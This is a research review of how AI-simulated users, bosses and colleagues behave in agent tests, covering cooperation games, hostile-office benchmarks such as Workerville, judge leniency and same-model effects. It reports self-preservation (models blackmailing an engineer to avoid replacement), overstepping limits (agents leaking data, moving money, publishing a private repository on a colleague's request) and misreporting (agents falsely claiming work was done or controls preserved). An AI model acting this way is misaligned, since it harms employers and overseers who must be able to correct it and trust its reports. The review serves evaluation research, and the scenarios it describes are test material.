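Simulated people thus seem too cooperative in sales and in most meetings, but not in formal debates. Four of Huang's five simulators also don't seem too cooperative in chats with an assistant. A single simulator can err in both directions. GPT-6 Luna acknowledged what the assistant had said after 26.0% of endorsements, compared with 5.5% for real users, but it also disputed endorsements more than three times as often as real users did. A simulated manager's friendly tone therefore doesn't reliably indicate how often she will object.

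### Misleading others

There is less evidence on whether simulated people mislead others as real ones do. The closest evidence is on evasive answers in CoCoEval, where GPT-4.1 gave none under a plain prompt. But models do mislead in some settings. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), model-driven players announced their next moves in a game about sustainability. Their actions differed from their announcements 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. Most false announcements were empty threats or named the wrong target. Players promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases.

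The reported results include no human players, so we can't tell from them whether 44% is too high or too low. They do suggest that models are able to mislead, so models probably avoid evasion in meetings because a plain request for a realistic meeting doesn't prompt them to be evasive.

### Cooperation games

In a cooperation game, researchers set the incentives and count the choices, so no judge model has to interpret a conversation. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. Several found models more cooperative or fairer than people, though few published enough detail to show by how much. Recent experiments give clearer figures and also test whether models respond to rule changes as people do.

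In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The prompt called the two actions blue and yellow to keep the models from recognising the game. People cooperate much less when their partner keeps changing, because they can't build trust or punish a defector later.

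| Share of cooperative choices | Same partner | Changing partners | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | −27.6 pp |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 pp |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | −5 pp |
| Phi Mini | 28.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 pp |

Averaged over both conditions, Phi Mini cooperated 39% of the time, close to the rate of about 42% for people, but its behaviour changed between conditions in the opposite direction to people's. These models are old and very small by current standards, and they might not have understood what a change of partner implies.

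*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120 units, everyone may lose all their savings, and the players know how likely that is. If they split the target equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

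Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, paid close to the equal share of 20 units at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid much more. When there was no risk and paying helped nobody, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four models paid between 18 and 37 units on average.

The models did react to other players. In games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the four steadier models paid, while the size of the risk explained at most 5%. A simulated colleague with the same tendency might respond to an agent's tone or generosity but treat trivial and dangerous requests in much the same way.

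People also cooperate less over time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared the Qwen 2.5 models with people in a ten-round game in which each player decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a common pot that benefits all four players. People start by giving about half and then give less and less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and they didn't drop in the last round even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. In a long test, a simulated colleague might therefore drift from its assigned temper but keep cooperating when exploited, where a person would cooperate less.

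### Why might models cooperate too much?

The most common explanation is that developers train models to be helpful assistants. The best way to check this is to compare a model before that training, called a base model, with the finished assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 such pairs on how well they predict 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

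The assistants did better in games that people play only once, in choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues infer that assistant training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave. Such predictions work until a partner's earlier moves give people a reason to retaliate or return a favour. A simulated coworker who deals with an agent all day has earlier moves of this kind to react to. However, predicting a choice is easier than playing a character, and the base models needed a rigid answer format to work at all.

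Studies of how models play, rather than what they predict, conflict on whether assistant training makes models more cooperative. In Teo's experiment, base models gave less than assistants in the first round and still gave less in rounds 6 to 10, by 8% of the possible range. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3-8B's internal tendency to cooperate was already present in the base model and that assistant training weakened it. Base models in Teo's game also reduced their contributions less over time than assistants did, so assistant training can't be what keeps contributions from falling.

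Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that simply renaming the actions could change how much models cooperated. Three larger models cooperated in every round when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the models had to answer without reasoning first. With neutral labels, they no longer did so. Wording can't be the whole explanation, since most of Gao and Raffo's models cooperated heavily in a game about colours. In the shared-pool game, too, replacing phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones hardly changed how much most models paid.

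Assistant training may also help explain why some simulated users argue so much. A good assistant corrects errors, and GPT-6 Luna corrected errors while playing someone who believed them. If so, behaving like an assistant makes a simulated person too agreeable in a sales conversation and too critical in a factual one.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that models lack a stake in the outcome, because they only predict what a cooperative person would do, while that person actually gives something up. They tested 540 agents from three model families in a game about drawing on shared supplies. One version only described the payoffs. In another, each agent had a reserve that shrank every round, and agents were permanently removed when their reserves ran out. These lasting consequences changed the agents' stated strategies in two of the three families.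 But no agent adopted the free rider's strategy of taking as much as possible whatever the others do, which about 30% of people adopt in comparable experiments.

The test is weak, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, because the program granted every request in full, so no agent could harm another or free-ride. More strikingly, 13 of the 60 Claude agents with a shrinking reserve ran out of supplies. The Claude agents asked for an average of 13.4 units per round when they needed 13.75, holding back for a group that gained nothing from it.

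Stating a selfish goal in the prompt can produce some of the behavior that real stakes might. When told in the shared-pool game that only its own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3, but it still contributed 19.8 at 10% risk. The lack of stakes also can't explain every difference between simulated and real people, because the paid participants in the τ-bench experiments had nothing at stake either and were still less polite than the models.

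Too much knowledge explains misplaced objections better than it explains excess cooperation. Economists use the term "curse of knowledge" for cases where people who know something can't imagine not knowing it, and Huang suggests that GPT-6 Luna reacted like an expert checking facts. If so, the prompt that limited its knowledge should have stopped it from disputing challenges it considered wrong, but it did not.

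Knowledge of the textbook solution should make models less cooperative in games, because that solution is often to contribute nothing. When asked which strategy paid more at a given risk, three of the models in the shared-pool game usually answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions did not. A simulated manager might likewise answer correctly that a request should be refused and then approve it.

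The last explanation is that a model's simulated people vary too little from one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine open models that played a repeated cooperation game with neighbours in a network of 625 players. The model whose average came closest to that of people was a version of Llama 4. Its players cooperated in 29.1% of rounds on average, compared with 36.8% for people. The standard deviation between individuals was 6.9 points for the model and 17.0 for people. Some people cooperated most of the time and others almost never, while the simulated players nearly all cooperated at similar rates.

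Giving the players different personas or randomness settings made little difference. Teo found that a higher randomness setting spreads a model's choices more widely without creating distinct types of player. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random. This brought the spread of choices closer to that of people in most conditions, but the simulated players still didn't respond to their neighbours' earlier choices as people do.

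Low variety means that an error in the model's typical behaviour affects nearly every character it plays, though low variety alone doesn't make the model too cooperative or too hostile. A developer who runs a hundred tests with the same simulator model may never see how an agent copes with the rare colleague who refuses everything or the one who approves everything.

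## What do hostile bosses and colleagues do to the results, and how realistic are they?

If simulator models rarely produce difficult colleagues on their own, designers of misconduct tests have to script them, such as a boss who tells the agent to skip an approval or a coworker who wants a confidential file. The designers also decide how hostile the office is, and that decision can change the results as much as the choice of agent does. In one benchmark, the same six models leaked protected information in 2.4% of runs in the mildest office and 63.6% in the most hostile one.

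### The same tasks in sixteen offices

To produce those figures, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, wrote 210 tasks in fields such as finance, health, scheduling and software development. Each task contains an opportunity for misconduct, and the agent has five turns to do the work in a closed environment with files, funds, approval records and message channels. They ran every task in 16 versions of this environment, which differ in three influences on the agent: messages from a supervisor, messages and forum posts from peers (AI agents rather than people), and notes in its long-term memory about what happened before.

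Each influence can be positive, neutral or negative. A positive supervisor insists on approvals and reversible steps, while a negative one wants immediate progress and asks the agent to act before anyone has checked, or to send out restricted material. Positive peers warn against shortcuts, and negative peers recommend them. A negative memory may contain grudges, conspiracy theories or stories of earlier teams that acted first and treated approval as a formality.

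After each run, a judge model checks for three kinds of misconduct: unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations such as moving money or changing access rights, and production deviation, which means quietly doing the work badly or falsely reporting it as done. The table shows how often agents disclosed protected information in the 182 tasks where disclosure was possible, averaged over the six models.

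| Supervisor | Peers | Memory | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 16.5% |
| Positive | Neutral | Neutral | 5.3% |
| Neutral | Positive | Neutral | 2.4% |
| Neutral | Neutral | Positive | 3.7% |
| Negative | Neutral | Neutral | 51.7% |
| Neutral | Negative | Neutral | 23.4% |
| Neutral | Neutral | Negative | 40.9% |
| Negative | Negative | Neutral | 63.6% |
| Negative | Neutral | Negative | 58.9% |
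| Neutral | Negative | Negative | 60.2% |
| Negative | Negative | Negative | 52.3% |
| Positive | Negative | Neutral | 27.6% |
| Negative | Positive | Neutral | 46.3% |
| Positive | Neutral | Negative | 45.5% |
| Neutral | Positive | Negative | 59.6% |
| Positive | Positive | Negative | 55.5% |

Switching a single influence from positive to negative raised the three kinds of misconduct by between 21.4 and 47.5 percentage points. Switching the peers produced both the smallest increase, in disclosure (from 2.2% to 23.6%), and the largest, in destructive operations (from 4.5% to 52.0%). These figures compare a positive influence with a negative one, so the effect looks larger than it would against a neutral one. Compared with a neutral office, disclosure rose by 35.2 points with a negative supervisor, 24.4 with a negative memory and only 7.0 with negative peers.

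Agents had a lower disclosure rate with three negative influences than with two. When Luo and colleagues pool all the runs, the rate is 16.5% with no negative influence, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with three. (The table gives 52.3% for three because it counts each model equally.) On matched tasks, the rate in the office with three negative influences was 7.2 to 11.3 points below that in each office with two. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third negative influence adds little pressure and may bring contradictions. Agents might also become suspicious when the boss, the peers and their own notes all recommend the same wrongdoing, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Luo and colleagues had intended the all-negative office as an upper bound on misconduct, but it wasn't one. Test authors therefore can't assume that making everyone as bad as possible produces the worst case.

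In the mixed offices, where the supervisor and peers behaved in opposite ways, a supportive supervisor did not protect agents from bad peers, who still raised disclosure by 22.7 points and destructive operations by 38.9. Careful peers helped slightly when the supervisor was negative. They lowered disclosure by 6.3 points and destructive operations by 8.8, but did not significantly change the quality of the work.

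Agents with a negative memory behaved worse when they were also given a supportive supervisor and careful peers. Disclosure rose by 9.5 points, destructive operations by 7.7 and production deviation by 16.2. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can't be working the way resentful employees do, because supportive colleagues should reduce resentment. Another possible cause is that the memory changed along with the colleagues, since the negative memory is a conspiracy theory in one mixed office and complaints about the supervisor in another. For disclosure, this comparison also lacks about 30% of the possible pairs of runs.

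Hostile characters affected some models much more than others. A negative supervisor raised the share of runs with any misconduct from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9% to 21.4% for Tencent's HY-3. Models also had different weaknesses. With negative peers, GPT-5.2 carried out destructive operations in 80.1% of runs instead of 18.3%, while its disclosure rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed less with negative peers than with neutral ones. Each model attempted each task only once per office, so small differences may be chance, and stronger models have since replaced most of the six tested. Even so, a test with only one kind of hostile character could easily rank these models in the wrong order.

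### What the negative boss actually says

The supervisor sends only scripted messages, on a fixed schedule over the five turns. If the agent refuses in the first turn, the supervisor can't respond by relenting, explaining or reporting the agent. The peers have more freedom because each runs in its own session and can exchange messages with the agent, but the version of the office determines which side they take.

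In one task, the agent audits accounts and servers during a software release. The negative supervisor tells it to use a tool called "board_pressure_disclosure_workflow" immediately, try other workflows if that fails, and write the justification later. Few real companies would give a tool that name. In another task, Qwen 3.5 Plus had to coordinate the release of some documents, once with careful peers and once with negative ones. With careful peers, it sent short status updates and withheld the documents until it had approval. With negative peers, it ran the disclosure workflow in all five turns, moved 600 units of money to a temporary address and sent five emails outside the company, while claiming in its messages that it was preserving controls.

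Luo and colleagues draw a parallel with research on abusive supervision, which finds that employees whose bosses mistreat them are more likely to harm the company, partly in retaliation. But in Workerville the negative supervisor asks for the harmful act, which complicates the parallel. An agent that leaks a file on its boss's orders is obeying, which is almost the opposite of retaliating. Luo and colleagues accept that the mechanisms differ, but their design can't separate the effect of hostile treatment from the effect of a harmful order.

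A cleaner experiment would keep the orders the same and change only how people treat the agent. The prompts in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) come closer, and none of them asks the agent to do anything improper. In one version, the agent has worked with its team for 18 months, and colleagues say they value its judgment. In the other, some employees doubt that AI can handle sensitive information, and an upcoming review will decide whether the agent keeps its role.

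In Workerville, three researchers reviewed every task and then confirmed that each version of the office contained the intended signals. For each kind of misconduct, three researchers also labelled 200 runs, half of them safe, and the judge model agreed with them on 95.0% to 98.0% of the runs. That agreement is high, though the team also used the same runs to choose the judge from three candidates. All the reviewers belonged to the research team. The misconduct rates are therefore a fairly reliable record of how agents reacted to these messages, but nobody compared the simulated supervisors with real ones, so there is no evidence on how closely the messages resemble what bosses write.

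### Blackmail by email

The best-known test with a hostile office, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, June 2025), uses even less simulation. It gave models a fictional scenario and access to an invented company's emails. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents that cover up crimes, the models often resisted the company and their own replacement to protect their original goal, sometimes through blackmail.

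An earlier version of the scenario appeared in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of those models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes it in his own post called *Agentic Misalignment*. The emails in the scenario imply that the company will soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. No model has to play the engineer, because he appears only in the emails and the test measures what the agent does with them.

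Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. VentureBeat reported that leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when their goals conflicted with the company's and they were also threatened with replacement. In other scenarios, agents had the chance to leak defence blueprints or, in the most extreme case, to take actions that could lead to someone's death.

The dilemma looks contrived, because an office would rarely have one person who controls the agent's future, has a damaging secret, and leaves evidence of both in emails the agent can read. Many companies also offer other ways to object, such as a compliance office or a second manager. Francesca Gomez (2025) adapted the safeguards companies use against insider threats for AI agents, and found that giving agents a channel for escalating their concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%.

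This criticism is a decisive reason not to read the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast. It matters less when the scenario is used as a stress test, because a contrived case can still show whether a model would ever choose blackmail. However, the result applies only to agents that treat the case as real, and whether they do is a separate problem.

A small rerun suggests that newer models do not misbehave in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts meant to improve ethical reasoning, repeated the blackmail scenario and one on corporate espionage with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. All four refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers broke off before the model had reached a decision, but every time the model rejected blackmail in its reasoning up to that point. Each condition had only three runs, and an agent that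 blackmails in one run out of five would not blackmail in any of three runs about half the time.

Even a larger rerun would be hard to interpret, because the models may have become better behaved or may have learned a famous scenario. Scripted emails are especially vulnerable to this problem, since the published test contains the exact words that the next agent will receive. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

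### Less theatrical pressure

Simulated colleagues can lead an agent into unsafe behaviour even without a dramatic storyline. Some tasks in OpenAgentSafety pair a well-meaning user with a simulated colleague who has malicious goals. Across seven models from 2024 and 2025, Vijayvargiya et al. found unsafe behaviour in 44.9% to 69.2% of these tasks. Several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. Persuasive customers also obtained large unauthorised discounts.

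Some models resisted a malicious user better than a malicious colleague. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks in which the user had bad intentions, and DeepSeek-V3 in 33.3%. Both rates more than doubled when the user was well-meaning but a colleague was malicious. The tasks also differed between the two cases, but a plausible explanation is that models have learned to refuse openly harmful instructions, while a coworker's request looks like ordinary business.

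When the user meant well and no simulated colleague took part, the models still behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a secret access key directly into a company's code because this was the quickest way to finish. All these rates may be too low. Two human experts examined 100 of GPT-4o's runs. Leaving out those in which it never reached the danger, they considered 90.4% unsafe, while the judge model rated only 45.2% of the same runs unsafe.

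Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested more ordinary pressure in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. Twelve models acted as Penny, a purchasing assistant in the Slack workspace of a simulated company. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer toner, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and added no other pressure, ten of the models always obeyed it.

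Models often broke the rule when the simulated office gave them a reason to. Managers with tight budgets, a board policy on saving money, reports of what other companies did and employees with deadlines all caused large drops in compliance. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Merely mentioning in the prompt that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, though five other models still complied every time. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it.

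Employees could also persuade a rule-breaking agent to follow the rules again. A test where everyone pushes the agent the same way can easily miss this effect. Okamoto and Ansel Erol have since built another test, *PACT*. According to Luo and colleagues, it varies pressure from supervisors and users when the agent has an oversight role.

An agent may favour its boss even if the boss says nothing, and a test that looks only for reactions to threats would miss this. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on an investment scenario, changing only the two sentences of the prompt that said whether the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Models that reported to the chief executive tended to serve the chief executive's interests, even at the organisation's expense and despite instructions to be objective.

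### How often does such a boss turn up?

The rates so far are conditional: they tell us what an agent does given a certain kind of boss or colleague. To estimate how often an agent would misbehave at work, we also need to know how common such people are. If w is the share of workdays as hostile as Workerville's offices with two negative influences, and all other days resemble its neutral office, the overall disclosure rate is

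w × 60.1% + (1 − w) × 16.5%

With an invented w of 5%, this gives 3.0% + 15.7%, or about 18.7%. The hostile days would account for only 16% of the disclosures. The result isn't very sensitive to small errors in w:

| Share of hostile workdays | Overall disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 18.7% |
| 20% | 25.2% |
| 100% | 60.1% |

The 60.1% rate is more than three times the 18.7% rate in Workerville's neutral office, and even 18.7% probably overstates the risk on an ordinary day, because the neutral office still tempts the agent to leak data. In one neutral example, a vendor demands a full table of job applicants' personal data before a deadline, an outside partner recommends the disclosure workflow, and someone posing as the owner says that approvals can be reconstructed later. Only the supervisor, the peers and the memory are neutral. If 5% of days were hostile, 10% brought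 a temptation of this kind with neutral colleagues, and the remaining 85% offered nothing to leak, the overall rate would be about 4.7%, and hostile days would account for almost two thirds of the disclosures.

Surveys of abusive supervision would be a poor source for w. They ask employees about treatment such as ridicule or angry outbursts, whereas the negative supervisor in Workerville orders the agent to break rules, and a boss may do one without the other. A company could get a more useful weight from its own records by counting how often people request restricted material without approval or ask a colleague to skip a check. Benchmarks can't supply the weight either. In CoworkerBench, somebody works against the agent in 79 of the 100 tasks because its designers wanted to see how agents cope, not because they were estimating how often this happens in real workplaces.

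Leaving hostile people out creates the opposite error, making the agent look safer than it is. For example, an agent might leak information on 0.1% of ordinary days and on 60% of days when a colleague seriously tries to deceive it. If one day in 200 is of the second kind, the agent would leak about four times in 1,000 real days, compared with about once in 1,000 simulated days with friendly colleagues. Three of those four leaks would be to someone who had set out to get the information and probably knew how to use it. The simulator models that are too cooperative in meetings and sales conversations make this error likely unless the test's author deliberately includes a deceiver.

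The frequency of hostile requests also depends on the agent, because dishonest colleagues, unlike clumsy or overworked managers, adapt their requests to what it will tolerate. If employees discover that the agent sends restricted files to anyone who mentions a deadline, more of them will mention deadlines, and weighting such requests by last year's frequency will understate the risk. A high failure rate in tests of deliberate deception is therefore alarming even when such attempts are still rare.

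## Does it matter if the agent and the simulated people run on similar models?

Test designers often use one model in several roles. In CoworkerBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash plays the coworkers, grades the runs and is one of the eleven agents that Barres and colleagues tested. In Bank-World, Grok 4.7 played the manager whose approval the agents needed. It was also the only agent that never went beyond what the manager had approved. Grok may be more careful than the other agents, but it may also have been helped by a manager that wrote the way it does, in which case it would do less well with a human manager.

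### Four ways similarity could distort a result

The most obvious effect of using similar models is that the agent and the simulated people may understand each other too easily. An agent might ask a colleague for "the latest figures" and mean a particular file. A simulated colleague that runs on the same model may pick that file straight away, so the vague message causes the agent no trouble. A person might ask which file it meant or send the wrong one.

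Similar models may also share standards of acceptable conduct. Suppose an agent plans to tell a customer about a delay before the legal department has seen the wording. If the same model plays the manager, the manager may approve the plan by the same standards that led the agent to propose it.

When the agent and a simulated person share a blind spot, neither notices the problem. For example, both the agent and the simulated manager may overlook that the customer's contract requires written consent. This can hurt the agent as well as help it, because a colleague with different weaknesses might have reminded it of the requirement in time.

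A model may also recognise its own style in a message, and then trust the sender more or rate the work more highly.

These effects could arise even if nobody tells the simulator to favour an agent. They could also arise between different models, since two models from the same developer may be alike, and so may a model and another trained on its outputs.

### Similar models cooperate better in games

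The broadest evidence on mutual understanding comes from Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They had 23 open-weight models from eight families play games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself.

To measure how similar two models are, they compared what happens inside them. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its activations. Potter and colleagues gave both models the same texts, such as 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and recorded the activations. They then compared layers with a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

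CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per text and each column's average subtracted. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. A pair of models' final score is the average over all combinations of their layers, so even two copies of a model score below 1. The highest score was 0.92, for Phi-4 with itself. Models from the same family were usually more alike than models from different families, but the lowest score, 0.106, was for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

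The pairs played four cooperation games. The last column of the table shows how much the results improve, according to the fitted trend, if similarity rises from 0 to 1.

| Game | What the two models do | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One gives a one-word hint, the other guesses the secret word | 88% more correct guesses |
| Public good | Each pays into a pot that grows by 30% and is split equally | 35% more money |
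| Divide a dollar | Each demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands exceed $1 | 30% more money |
| Beauty contest | Each tries to name two thirds of the average of both numbers | 4.5% higher score |

The real pairs of models don't span the whole similarity scale. Correct guesses rose by about 66% between the least and most similar pairs, equivalent to going from six correct words out of 26 to ten. The effect was smallest in the beauty contest game, where the best answer is zero with any partner.

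The trend held when Potter and colleagues accounted for differences in the models' general ability. In the two money games, it also held when they accounted for how similar the players' choices were. Similarity in the early layers, which deal with words and their basic meanings, predicted cooperation best. This fits the idea that similar models process the same words in the same way.

However, it's unclear how much of this carries over to a simulated office. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have, and no player had a boss, a policy or a confidential file. In the word game, the guesser, unlike a colleague, couldn't ask what the hint meant. The team didn't vary similarity while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so another factor, such as overlapping training data, could explain both the similarity and the cooperation. When the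 team combined all four games and accounted for identical pairs, model family, shared vocabulary and size, similarity was still the strongest predictor, but going from the least to the most similar pair was associated with a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations.

In the same experiment, pairs of models brainstormed together and then each wrote a story, a biography, a haiku or a reason to take a vacation. The more similar the two models were, the fewer distinct ideas their texts contained, though quality showed no clear trend. A simulated colleague who resembles the agent may therefore be less likely to mention something the agent hasn't thought of.

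### Swapping the coworkers in CoworkerBench

Testing for a same-model advantage in office work requires several models that each play both the agent and the coworkers. Barres and colleagues ran this kind of test on 30 of their tasks, drawn at random. Each of three agents attempted every task three times with each of three models playing the coworkers, for a total of 810 runs. The table shows the pass rates. On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the same model plays both the agent and its coworkers.

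| Agent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash coworkers | Kimi K3.1 coworkers | GPT-6.2 Astra coworkers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.4% | 17.2% | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 28.9% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 51.1% | 55.0% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Average | 34.8% | 28.9% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, tested at its lowest reasoning effort, ranked first regardless of which model played the coworkers. Replacing DeepSeek, which usually plays the coworkers in this benchmark, did not significantly change any agent's pass rate.

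The individual figures can't reveal a same-model advantage directly, because some agents do better with everyone and some simulated coworkers may be easier for everyone. Removing both averages leaves what is peculiar to a pair:

Same-model effect = pair's pass rate − agent's average − coworkers' average + overall average

For DeepSeek with DeepSeek coworkers, this gives 24.4 − 20.9 − 34.8 + 31.6 = +0.3 percentage points. The other two matched pairs come to −5.8 points for Kimi K3.1 and −3.8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so there is no sign that agents benefit from working with copies of themselves. If anything, they did slightly worse, passing 28.5% of runs on average in matched pairs and about 33% in mismatched ones. Matched pairs also passed a slightly smaller share of individual checks, a measure less sensitive to a single mistake, at 77.3% compared with 79.1% for mismatched pairs.

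These differences are small compared with the noise. In a second set of runs of the same test, Kimi K3.1 passed 16.7% with DeepSeek coworkers instead of 28.9%. Using the second set in the first column of the table for all three agents changes the same-model effects to +0.3, −3.2 and −6.4 points, so the lack of a visible advantage doesn't depend on which set is used. But the 95% intervals extend 6.5 to 13.6 points in either direction, depending on the swap. A particular model could still have an advantage of a few points, and three models are too few to generalise from.

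Running on a similar model to the simulated people seems unlikely to turn a weak agent into a strong one. On the full set of 100 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also played the coworkers and served as judge, yet it came second to last among the eleven agents. Two customer-service experiments are consistent with this. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, GPT-5.5 had its lowest pass rate when another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, played the customer. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did worse when it also played the customer than when two of the three other models did. But each experiment tested only one agent, so those customers may have been harder for any agent.

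An agent's total can also stay stable while the tasks it passes change. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent, its pass rates on individual tasks correlated at 0.84 between two sets of runs with the same coworkers, but at only 0.47 between runs with DeepSeek coworkers and runs with Kimi coworkers. Its total fell by just 7.2 points. The other two agents showed no clear change of this kind. A developer who only wants a ranking can probably ignore the choice of simulator here, but one who studies failed tasks to find an agent's weaknesses may find different ones with different coworkers.

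Some of the four effects could still exist despite this result, because they could partly cancel out. Similar models may understand each other's messages more easily, which helps the agent, but they may also overlook the same problems, which can hurt it. Many of CoworkerBench's checks also depend on restraint, and an agent that understands a colleague perfectly can still promise her something it shouldn't.

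### What models accept when nobody gives them the rules

Barres and colleagues also tested how models judge the agents' conduct without CoworkerBench's written checks. Five models read each of 446 transcripts of workdays on the 30 tasks three times and answered whether the agent had handled the day well. They saw what the agent could see at the start of the day and everything it did afterwards, but not its reasoning or the name of its model. The regular judge had passed 214 of these runs and failed 232.

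| Judge without the checks | Accepted the passed runs | Rejected the failed runs | Difference for its own model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 69% | −33 pp |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 38% | −4 pp |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95% | 30% | −25 pp |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 30% | −24 pp |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 22% | +7 pp |

Four of the five models accepted more than half of the failed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra was stricter, but it also rejected 30% of the runs that had passed.

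The judges' written reasons help to separate shared standards from shared blind spots. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the five judges, classified what each judge had said about every failed check in the runs that judge accepted. Among checks that human reviewers had consistently rated fair, the judges named the problem but accepted the run anyway in 14% of cases. In 39% they described the act that failed the check and called it right, which is a difference of standards. In 47% they didn't mention the problem, which looks like a blind spot, although a judge writing two or three sentences may have noticed more than it wrote down.

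The television task shows such a difference. Five judges each read, three times, the two workdays on which GPT-6.2 Astra made the advertiser an unapproved offer. They accepted both workdays in all 30 readings, and in 19 of those the judge described the offer and approved of it. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote that the agent had the authority to schedule the slot, but the advertiser's contract required the sales manager's written agreement.

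The last column of the table gives the closest evidence on whether similarity matters. It shows how much more often a judge caught its own model's failures than the other judges did, minus the same difference on other models' runs. A negative figure means the judge was lenient towards its own model. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7 were clearly lenient, while the figures for the two Claude models could be due to chance.

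A judge can be lenient toward an agent that runs on the same model without preferring its own model's work, or even recognizing it. An agent presumably offers an unapproved slot because its model doesn't identify that as an error, and a judge running on the same model will often miss the error too. The runs an agent fails are therefore concentrated in the cases its own model judges worst. Difficulty may also contribute, because a model that misreads a complicated contract as an agent may misread it as a judge.

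The same could presumably happen with a simulated manager. If his instructions don't say that only he may release a slot, the model playing him may thank the agent for its quick work when a real sales manager would be furious. If the test permits any action he approves, this error turns a failure into a pass, and a manager who runs on the agent's own model would be especially likely to make it. A manager who merely fails to complain distorts the score less, as long as a written check still catches the act, but the agent loses a warning that might have led it to correct the mistake.

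The inference is limited because a judge reading a whole day has a different task from a simulated manager reading one message, and a persona that tells the manager to guard his authority could make him stricter than any of the five judges. Human reviewers confirmed the regular judge's verdicts, but they had the written checks in front of them, which is easier than working out the expectations alone. The professionals who took the agent's place in CoworkerBench broke many of the same rules, so some real colleagues would probably have let such breaches pass too.

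### Do judges favour their own work?

Grading against written checks seems to remove most of a judge's favouritism towards its own model in CoworkerBench. GPT-6.2 Astra and the usual judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both graded 60 runs, 30 from each model. DeepSeek was slightly more lenient than Astra towards both agents, and the gap was 0.2 percentage points larger for DeepSeek's own runs.

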